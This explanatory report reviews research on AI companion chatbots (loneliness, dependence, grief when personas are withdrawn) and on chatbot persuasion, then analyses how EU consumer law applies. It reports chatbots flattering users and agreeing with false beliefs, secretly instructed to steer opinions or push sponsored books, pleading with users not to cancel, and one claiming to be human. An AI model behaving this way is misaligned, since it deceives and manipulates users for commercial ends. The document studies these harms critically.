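De Freitas, who led the farewell study, had earlier found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people's loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale after they chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes. Talking to another person produced a similar drop. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and sitting alone doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people in the companion group.

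In a larger experiment in the same paper, nearly 1,400 people used one of three chatbots built on the same model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion, by 2.1 with an unemotional assistant, and not at all with a chatbot that could only do tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. Feeling heard explained most of the companion's advantage.

The week-long experiment is better evidence of relief from loneliness shortly after a chat than of lasting improvement. Loneliness fell after every daily session, by about six points on average, but it also declined gradually over the week in a control group that only filled in a questionnaire. Nobody followed the participants beyond seven days.

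Longer trials have mostly found less benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-year university students texted a fellow student they didn't know, talked to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal each day. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did improve students' mood compared with journaling. The researchers caution that their study does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier, and that isolated older people might benefit more than students, who have plenty of people to meet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also notes that the students in the human pairs had briefly met in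 person beforehand, so the comparison was not perfectly even.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found that chatting had no overall effect on social health or relationships. A smaller experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, found that friendly chats did not increase loneliness or feelings of dependency compared with journaling.

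Some results are more encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion app improved college students' well-being relative to that of students who did not get it. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide. A regulator who counts only the alleged deaths would miss any such benefit.

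### What happens over a year

Trials lasting a month can't detect slow changes, and the longer evidence is observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link.

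That fits the fear that chatbots displace friends. It could also mean that people who lose touch with friends turn to a chatbot, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. The link was weak, and almost two thirds of the original sample had dropped out. Of those who replied, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so many users can evidently stop.

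Other surveys suggest a mixed relationship between attachment and harm. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which more attached users reported greater well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who did not, but that among the users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. Both surveys measured people only once, so neither shows what caused what.

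### When a company changes or withdraws a persona

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. Some users reacted as if a partner had died, and Goutbeek writes that the company reversed course after reports of mourning and worsening mental health. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service, according to research summarised in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

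GPT-4o is the more revealing case because ChatGPT is a general assistant. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. OpenAI restored GPT-4o a few days later. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that from September the system could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

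It is unclear how many people felt this way, because a loud protest can come from a very small share of ChatGPT's users. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o up to March 2026. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found that they came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of those posts expressed a personal bond, and 13% were about work, including one from a creative professional whose business relied on the model. Many people were also angry that nobody had given them a choice.

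Grief of this kind is good evidence that people become attached to a persona, because they missed the old manner even though the service still worked and OpenAI presented the replacement as more capable. Grief is much weaker evidence that the persona had been harming them, since people also grieve for things that were good for them. The episodes also show that attachment gives the company a new way to hurt its customers, by changing or removing the product. A regulator who orders a company to tone down a persona could cause the same distress, which is a reason to require notice and a gradual change.

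### Who is most at risk, and how common is dependence?

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more or had used companion apps before ended up more dependent, and those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. These findings were exploratory, and the trial did not randomise these traits. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who most wanted company were more likely to see Replika as human-like, and that those who did reported a bigger effect on their relationships. Their measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it identifies people whom a persona affects strongly, for better or worse.

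Very lonely people may similarly have both the most to gain from companion chatbots and the most to lose. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites work linking heavy use and weak human support to worse outcomes.

The effects of sycophancy were spread more evenly. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that they were concentrated among people with few social ties or high trust in AI. If that holds up, the law's average-consumer test may suit agreeable personas, while personas that plead with users or claim to love them may need the test for vulnerable groups.

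The largest gap in the evidence is about children, because these trials recruited adults or university students. In a US survey cited by Goutbeek, 42% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend, and 19% as a romantic partner. Including friends' use inflates both figures, since several students may be describing the same person.

The best figures on adult use come from the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, with a sample matched to the UK census. In the previous year, a third of respondents had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, including 8% who did so every week and 4% who did so every day. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. A law that covers only dedicated companion apps would miss most of this use.

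Using a chatbot for support falls well short of depending on it. In a UK survey of 750 people described in Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, and one in 50 had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. The second figure is about fifteen people, and making that choice once is not dependence. A research review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats dependency-like use as documented in some subgroups but not yet measured as a population-wide effect. If a product has hundreds of millions of users, even a dependence rate well below one in 50 would affect a very large number of people, but these surveys don't establish the rate.

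## Does a tuned persona persuade people more?

People who feel close to a chatbot may also be more willing to take its advice, including advice on what to buy. Krook sees this as a main danger of personified chatbots, because a human-like manner makes people trust the chatbot, and that trust makes them easier to manipulate. If that is right, the hypothetical assistant's fourth behaviour, recommending an upgrade or a sponsor's product in the voice of a friend, should work better than an ordinary advertisement.

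Chatbots can be very persuasive, but tailoring their arguments to the individual usually adds little. In the two experiments below that varied warmth and measured people's judgments, a warm tone either made no difference or reduced persuasion. Flattery does increase trust. Most of the evidence concerns politics or personal beliefs, so it applies to shopping only by analogy.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

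Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had leading AI models compete with skilled humans to change strangers' minds. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about fourteen minutes, then rated it again. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models also moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

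The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims counted about as much as true ones.

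Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like than the fast one, but it persuaded them less. This doesn't fit well with the theory that a human-like manner makes an AI persuasive. The comparison doesn't isolate personality, because participants also felt less understood by the slowed-down AI. Still, an AI evidently doesn't need a persona to persuade people more than a professional does.

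In another part of the study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donating is closer to a consumer decision than forming a political opinion is, though giving away part of a small windfall is much easier than taking out a subscription.

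Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading matters less for a sale than for an election, because a customer may pay within minutes of the conversation.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

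In those experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through a conversation meant to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. Before the experiment began, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot that the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

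The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a broader three-question measure, the hidden argument had a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The chatbot's many small nudges did not add up, contrary to what people who fear slow, hidden influence usually assume. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

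People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. A passing mention is also a weak form of persuasion. A typical hidden attempt included around 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers as well as getting caught.

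Hidden steering could still influence shoppers. Few people bring up basic income, but someone who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation. An earlier phase of the same study suggests that a hidden instruction can work when the conversation is already on the relevant topic. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. The instruction shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the hidden argument about basic income, and more than half of the larger shift remained three weeks later.

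The chatbot also argued against people's existing beliefs, and only briefly. A companion chatbot that offers an upgrade to a user who is fond of it would be encouraging a purchase the user may already want to make, and it could repeat the offer as often as the company wanted.

### What does personalisation add?

The largest experiments on this question are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

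- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that included details such as age and party.
- They trained a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none of the methods ever added more than one point.

Other choices mattered more. Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to use "deep canvassing", a campaigning technique built on sympathetic listening and personal stories, made it less persuasive than that basic instruction. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

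The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would change the user's mind, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least twelve. This made the open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive. Companies use the same basic method to make a chatbot more likeable, so a company could optimise for persuasion without changing its chatbot's warmth. But the chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

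Some studies seem to show a much larger benefit from personalisation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans.

The studies disagree in large part because they compared different things. The 81.7% is an increase in odds, which sounds larger than the same effect in percentage points. It also compares a personalised AI with human debaters, so it combines the effect of the personal information with the effect of debating an AI. GPT-4 without the information also did better than humans, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results, from 820 people spread over four conditions, don't establish that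 the information made the difference.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found the same problem in other studies. In one series of political experiments, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy, but when the researchers added a group with an unpersonalised chatbot, they found no significant difference between the two. In a well-known study of conspiracy theories, every persuasive conversation was personalised. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that belief fell by about 21% in that study, but without an unpersonalised version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to personalisation.

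According to the survey, researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best. Answering someone's own reasons for a belief is different from mentioning their job. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also gave models people's reasons and still found a gain of less than a point. A likelier explanation is that users tell any chatbot their objections during the conversation, so supplying them beforehand adds little.

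These experiments fixed in advance what the chatbot would argue for. An advertiser can also use personal information to choose which product to promote and when, and that choice may be worth far more than better wording.

### Does warmth persuade?

Yazan and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments to vary warmth and personalisation separately. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city where experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same arguments with everyone. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, and the personalised version explained the arguments through the participant's work or hobbies.

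The plain assistant shifted people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personalisation alone each reduced that shift by about 7 points out of 100, but a version with both did about as well as the plain one. Style made no detectable difference to what people decided. With every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

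Emojis and phrases like "Great question" only crudely imitate a personality, and most participants finished in about twelve minutes, so the experiment can't show how months of friendly conversation would affect people. The disadvantage of warmth also became statistically unclear once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who found a chatbot warmer also gave more to charity, but this correlation may arise because generous people see others as warmer. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that a friendly tone persuades by itself, but it doesn't rule out that a long relationship does.

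### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth could still harm customers by making a chatbot's advice worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

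The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training increased the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, a relative rise of about 60%. The largest increase, 8.6 points, was on medical questions.

The gap between the warm and original models widened when a user might most want a sympathetic reply, to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

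The researchers checked whether any retraining would have raised error rates as much. They trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, and those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth seems to be the cause. System prompts that told the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

These results qualify the earlier finding by Maiya and colleagues that training a character hardly changes a model's scores on common ability tests. Four of the five warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that ran only those tests could conclude that the new personality was harmless and miss the errors that appear when a sad or mistaken user asks an open question.

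The study did not measure how the models affected people, and none of its questions was about shopping. A large company may also have better ways of combining warmth with accuracy. But customers often arrive with a mistaken belief about a product, such as that a supplement will cure their insomnia, and a warm assistant with this weakness would be more likely to agree.

### Flattery and trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects the person receiving it. They first compared advice from eleven models with advice from humans and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. The Decoder quotes one example, in which a visitor to a park without bins asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree. The top human answer was that visitors should take their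 rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

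They also liked the chatbot better. In that experiment and another based on imagined quarrels, people trusted the flattering version 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. This may be why flattery is commercially useful, since people who discount a salesman's compliments may take a chatbot's agreement as an impartial judgment.

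In the imagined quarrels, the researchers also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. The endorsement changed their judgment, so a company would not have fixed the problem by making its chatbot sound colder but leaving it just as agreeable.

Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference they found may therefore come from people disliking the chatbot that criticised them. They also measured people's intention to return but didn't check whether they did. Even so, willingness to return is the result most relevant to a subscription business, because it bears on whether customers keep paying. The experiments don't show that a flattered customer is easier to sell to, because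 nobody in them had to decide whether to buy anything.

### Sponsored advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on product decisions. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. Without telling the participants, they had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

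Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. They could also swap their book for one dollar, and they got a second chance to do so after learning which books were sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping their book after learning the truth |
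|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (no clear change) |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

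Instructing the chatbot to persuade changed people's choices, and this worked about equally well with all five models tested. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The chatbots had no special personality and no prior relationship with the customer, so a company can steer a purchase without an engineered companion. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) also had a chatbot steer people towards one of two products, in an earlier simulated shopping task. Neither experiment tested whether a companion the customer had known for months would steer them further.

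The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was too small to be statistically significant, although the researchers had predicted that labels would weaken persuasion. Even when people could see the labels, they were poor at identifying which books the chatbot had favoured, perhaps because they didn't think of a labelled promotion as bias.

The chatbot was less persuasive when it had to hide its intent and avoid suspicion, as in the experiment on basic income. The open sales pitch added about 41 percentage points to the 20% expected by chance, and the hidden one added about 21. But here the hidden pitch still shifted many choices, because everyone had come to pick a book.

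The result applies more directly to a sponsor's product than to a paid upgrade. Participants were getting a book anyway, and the chatbot only influenced which one. Between 30% and 39% preferred keeping their book to taking the dollar, with no clear differences between the versions. Persuasion therefore didn't make people value a book more than they otherwise would, and a company needs that increase in value when it asks a user to start paying.

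The same figures make it hard to show that anyone lost out. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others, whereas a real sponsor might pay to promote a poor or overpriced product. Only about one in twenty participants who had talked to a persuading chatbot changed their minds and took the dollar when they learned the truth. A regulator looking for regretful customers would have found few, even though the open sales pitch redirected roughly two in five choices.

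## How does unfair commercial practice law in the EU and UK apply today?

Most of the e-book buyers whom a chatbot had steered kept their books when they learned the truth, but that would not protect the company under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). A court or authority can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. A trait that emerged by accident in training can therefore be unlawful.

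A court first asks whether a trader has engaged in a commercial practice. It then checks a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. If none applies, it asks whether the practice is misleading or aggressive, and finally whether it falls short of "professional diligence", a catch-all standard. A practice not on the blacklist must also be likely to change a transactional decision.

### Is a personality a commercial practice?

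The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) expressly covers digital services and any "act, omission, course of conduct or representation" directly connected with supplying them. What a chatbot writes to a subscriber can therefore count as the company's commercial practice.

The company's best objection rests on recital 7, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the directive's rules. The recital limits the directive to practices "directly related to influencing consumers' transactional decisions" and excludes those with mainly other purposes. A chatbot that comforts a grieving user isn't obviously selling anything. But the directive applies throughout a contract, and a company that had tested the chatbot's comforting manner for its effect on renewals would struggle to show that the manner had some other main purpose.

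A chatbot's plea to stay when the user tries to cancel is as clearly a commercial practice as a pitch to upgrade, and a plea after an ordinary goodbye probably is too.

### Disguised advertising and the blacklist

The blacklist is closed, so a court cannot add to it by analogy. Several entries nearly cover what a persona might do.

Point 11 bans paid promotion in "editorial content in the media" unless the trader makes the payment clear. A user may trust a chatbot's answer as much as a magazine article, but a company could argue that a private conversation is neither editorial content nor media.

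Point 11a, a later addition, fits better. It bans search results that include paid advertisements without clearly disclosing them. If a user asks an assistant to find a laptop and it recommends a sponsor's model without labelling it as an advertisement, the company is in breach, provided the answer counts as a search result. Elsewhere the directive describes a product query as "a keyword, phrase or other input", which is broad enough to cover a question in a chat. But a companion chatbot that mentions a sponsor's face cream unprompted, during a conversation about a bad day, isn't answering a query.

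The rules on misleading omissions partly fill that gap. Under Article 7, a trader misleads consumers by not identifying the commercial intent of a practice, if the context doesn't make it apparent and the omission is likely to change a consumer's decision. EU e-commerce law also requires advertisements to be clearly identifiable, and Article 7 treats that information as material. An unlabelled sponsored recommendation in a friend's voice is therefore the easiest of the hypothetical assistant's behaviours to challenge.

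Even here, the company could argue that the persuasion, rather than the missing label, changed people's choices. In the e-book experiment, labels made no statistically clear difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. That argument fails under point 11a, because the authority need not prove any effect.

It is harder to argue that the upgrade pitch hides its commercial purpose, since most users will realise that the company wants to sell its own subscription. The sales motive was fairly plain when Replika's character allegedly suggested that the user might "upgrade to the pro version together", so a complaint that the pitch put pressure on the user is more promising than one that it was disguised.

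Chatbot personas can be compared to influencers. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, as summarised by the law firm Wiggin (2022), an influencer who hides a commercial element may mislead followers, falsely pose as a consumer or, in severe cases, act aggressively. Even a free product or a percentage from a link can be a commercial element. The brand can also be liable, and editorial control is one factor. A chatbot company that writes the persona and inserts the promotion has a great deal of editorial control.

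Point 22 of the blacklist also bans *posing as a non-trader*. It would cover a companion that says "nobody pays me to tell you this" when a sponsor does, and arguably one that claims to have bought the face cream itself, but not one that merely sounds like a friend. The company could reply that nobody thinks software uses face cream, but that reply is weaker if the chatbot has been insisting that it is human, as a Meta chatbot did with the 76-year-old man.

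Point 30 bans explicitly telling consumers that if they don't buy, the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk. A chatbot character that says "they'll delete me if you cancel" makes much the same appeal to pity, but it isn't the trader and has no job. A court reading the closed list literally would probably have to treat the statement as false or as pressure instead, and then ask whether it was likely to change the consumer's decision.

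Two other entries depend less on how human the character seems. Point 28 bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, so a persona that tells a child to get the premium version risks breaching the ban whatever its tone. Point 26 bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by remote media, which could cover a companion that keeps messaging a former subscriber to ask them to come back.

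A clear label usually keeps an advertisement from being disguised, but some critics object to the advertisement itself. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) argues against treating advertising inside companion apps as normal, because users expect intimacy, trust and validation from these conversations. The directive does not prohibit advertising itself, and its recitals allow legitimate product placement.

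### When is "I miss you" misleading?

Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it gives false information about certain matters or if its overall presentation deceives consumers about them. These matters include the nature of the product, its main characteristics and the motives for the practice. A chatbot's claim to have feelings could be a false statement about what the customer is buying.

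Under Article 12, a court or authority can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The company might therefore weaken its own case by arguing that nobody knows whether an AI can feel, since that would suggest it has no adequate evidence that its assistant misses anyone.

A better defence is that the sentence was not a factual claim. The directive allows for statements that people are not meant to take literally, so a vampire in a role-play can say it has waited centuries for the user. The same line is more troubling from a general assistant that has given no hint of fiction, particularly on a cancellation screen.

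Article 6's reference to motives may be more useful than the debate about machine feelings. Suppose a company adds "I'm lonely without you" because tests showed that it reduced cancellations. The company has then given the user a false reason for the message. This is the hidden element that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require for manipulation. Article 6 can apply if the false reason is likely to affect whether the user stays subscribed.

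### Can affection be a position of power?

The plea to stay fits the rules on aggressive practices better. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision. A sad message is hardly harassment or coercion, so the case depends on undue influence. The European Parliament and Council define this as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

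The definition doesn't limit power to money or legal authority. A companion company decides whether the character remembers the user, how it behaves and whether it will exist next month. It also holds a record of what the user has confided. The users who mourned GPT-4o learned that OpenAI had power over something they valued. The company's power lies in its control over the character, which matters to the user because of their affection for it. Paradot used such control when it required payment for the character's memories.

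Selling tickets to fans who love a singer or football club, however, isn't undue influence. The company must also *exploit* its position to apply *pressure*, and two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice suggest what that means.

In *Orange Polska* (2019), couriers waited while customers signed telephone contracts. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself but could become so through the courier's additional conduct, such as telling the customer that his employer may give him a bad assessment if they don't sign. This appeals to sympathy for someone the customer has just met. A plea from a character the user has talked to every day for a year could plausibly exert more pressure.

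*Compass Banca* (2024) is less helpful to users. An Italian bank offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and customers tended to think they had to take both. Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, called this an aggressive practice and fined the bank €4.7 million. As *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) explains, the Court held that presenting the offers together did not by itself involve pressure, even if it was likely to bias customers. The practice could still be misleading, because customers could think the loan required the insurance.

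Under this distinction, the rules on aggressive practices fit a pleading farewell better than a more effective one. "Please don't leave, I need you!" applies pressure. In the farewell experiment, "before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people much longer by making them curious, and curiosity isn't obviously pressure. The second message might be misleading if the chatbot had nothing particular to say.

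*Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* interprets undue influence more broadly, arguing that habit-forming designs exert it by making average consumers spend more time online than they otherwise would. On that reading, the hook could be an aggressive practice even though it is friendly. *Compass Banca* makes this argument harder to sustain, because an authority would have to find pressure as well as a habit-forming design.

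Article 9 lists factors a court must consider, including timing, persistence and unreasonable obstacles to ending a contract. Nomi's character begged when the researchers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, so the timing weighs against the company. One message is a small obstacle, but a user who had to argue with the character before reaching the cancel button would have a much stronger case.

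Another factor is whether the trader exploits a specific misfortune that it knows about and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A user may tell a companion chatbot about a death in the family within minutes. The 2005 directive's drafters had no reason to consider whether a company knows about the death if only its software has processed the message. But the company would find it difficult to plead ignorance if it stored the death in the chatbot's memory and used it to time an offer.

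### Agreeableness and professional diligence

Only Article 5 can cover flattery that contains no false claim and applies no pressure. An authority must show that the company fell short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, judged by honest market practice and good faith. It must also show that the flattery materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour.

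The first part is feasible to prove because the GPT-4o episode made sycophancy a known risk. A company that still released a model without testing for it, or over its own staff's objections, would struggle to show that it had been careful. It could not defend itself by saying that its competitors did the same, because the standard is *honest* market practice.

The larger obstacle is proving distortion, which requires showing that the company appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and thereby caused them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Customers who renew because they enjoy an agreeable assistant may be making an informed choice. The directive's recitals also protect ordinary marketing that affects people's perceptions without impairing their judgment. Cheng and colleagues found that flattered users were more willing to return, but did not find that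 they misunderstood what they were paying for.

Sycophancy is easier to challenge when it concerns a purchase. If a user asks whether the expensive plan is worth it and the assistant says yes regardless of their needs, the advice may mislead them about the product's benefits. If the assistant confirms a user's belief that a sponsor's supplement will cure their insomnia, point 17 of the blacklist may apply, since it bans false claims that a product can cure illnesses or dysfunctions. A generally agreeable manner that isn't tied to such a sale is probably lawful under the directive.

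### Whose decision has to change?

A chatbot's plea that stops someone from cancelling affects a decision to keep a product, which the definition of a "transactional decision" expressly includes. It is less certain whether the definition covers a plea that only keeps someone chatting for another minute. The definition does not mention time spent, and although the Commission's guidance counts continued use, it does not bind courts.

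Courts must normally assess a practice's effect on the average consumer, and *Compass Banca* clarified how rational the law assumes that person to be. The Italian court had asked whether the standard should account for bounded rationality, the finding that people decide with limited attention and predictable errors. The Court of Justice kept the existing standard but accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update. A court must still find it "duly established" that the practice would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances, so a risk of bias alone is not enough.

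Experiments like the e-book study could help establish that. They cannot decide the case alone, because the average-consumer test is expressly not statistical and national judges must use their own judgment. The Court also pointed to circumstances beyond bias, such as that loan applicants usually need the money. A judge could similarly consider that a user was distressed when a companion chatbot offered an upgrade.

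When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the law considers its effect on the average member of that group. An authority could therefore judge an app advertised to lonely people by its likely effect on an average lonely person, without showing that loneliness is an infirmity that makes them vulnerable.

Without such targeting, the authority would need the separate rule for vulnerable consumers. Article 5 lists infirmity, age and credulity, but recital 19 introduces a similar list with "such as", which suggests that other characteristics may count. In guidance adopted on 17 December 2021, the European Commission accepts that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation. For highly personalised practices, it allows an assessment from the perspective of the single person affected. That approach would suit a companion that has adapted to one user for a year, but the Court has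 not endorsed it for chatbots.

The guidance also has a section on dark patterns. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the Commission applies the ordinary UCPD tests to them, whatever the design is called. The firm thinks that calling something a dark pattern implies a conscious decision by the trader, which is difficult to prove. An authority can avoid this difficulty by proving an unfair practice, because it can obtain an order to stop one without showing intent.

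### Why the Digital Services Act misses most chatbots

The EU also specifically bans dark patterns. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their free and informed choices. This ban might seem to apply to a chatbot that pleads with users.

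The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public at their request. A private conversation with a company's model isn't spread to the public. A public gallery of characters written by users might meet the definition, so parts of Character.AI could qualify. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, and counts custom applications and persistent conversations among its platform-like features.

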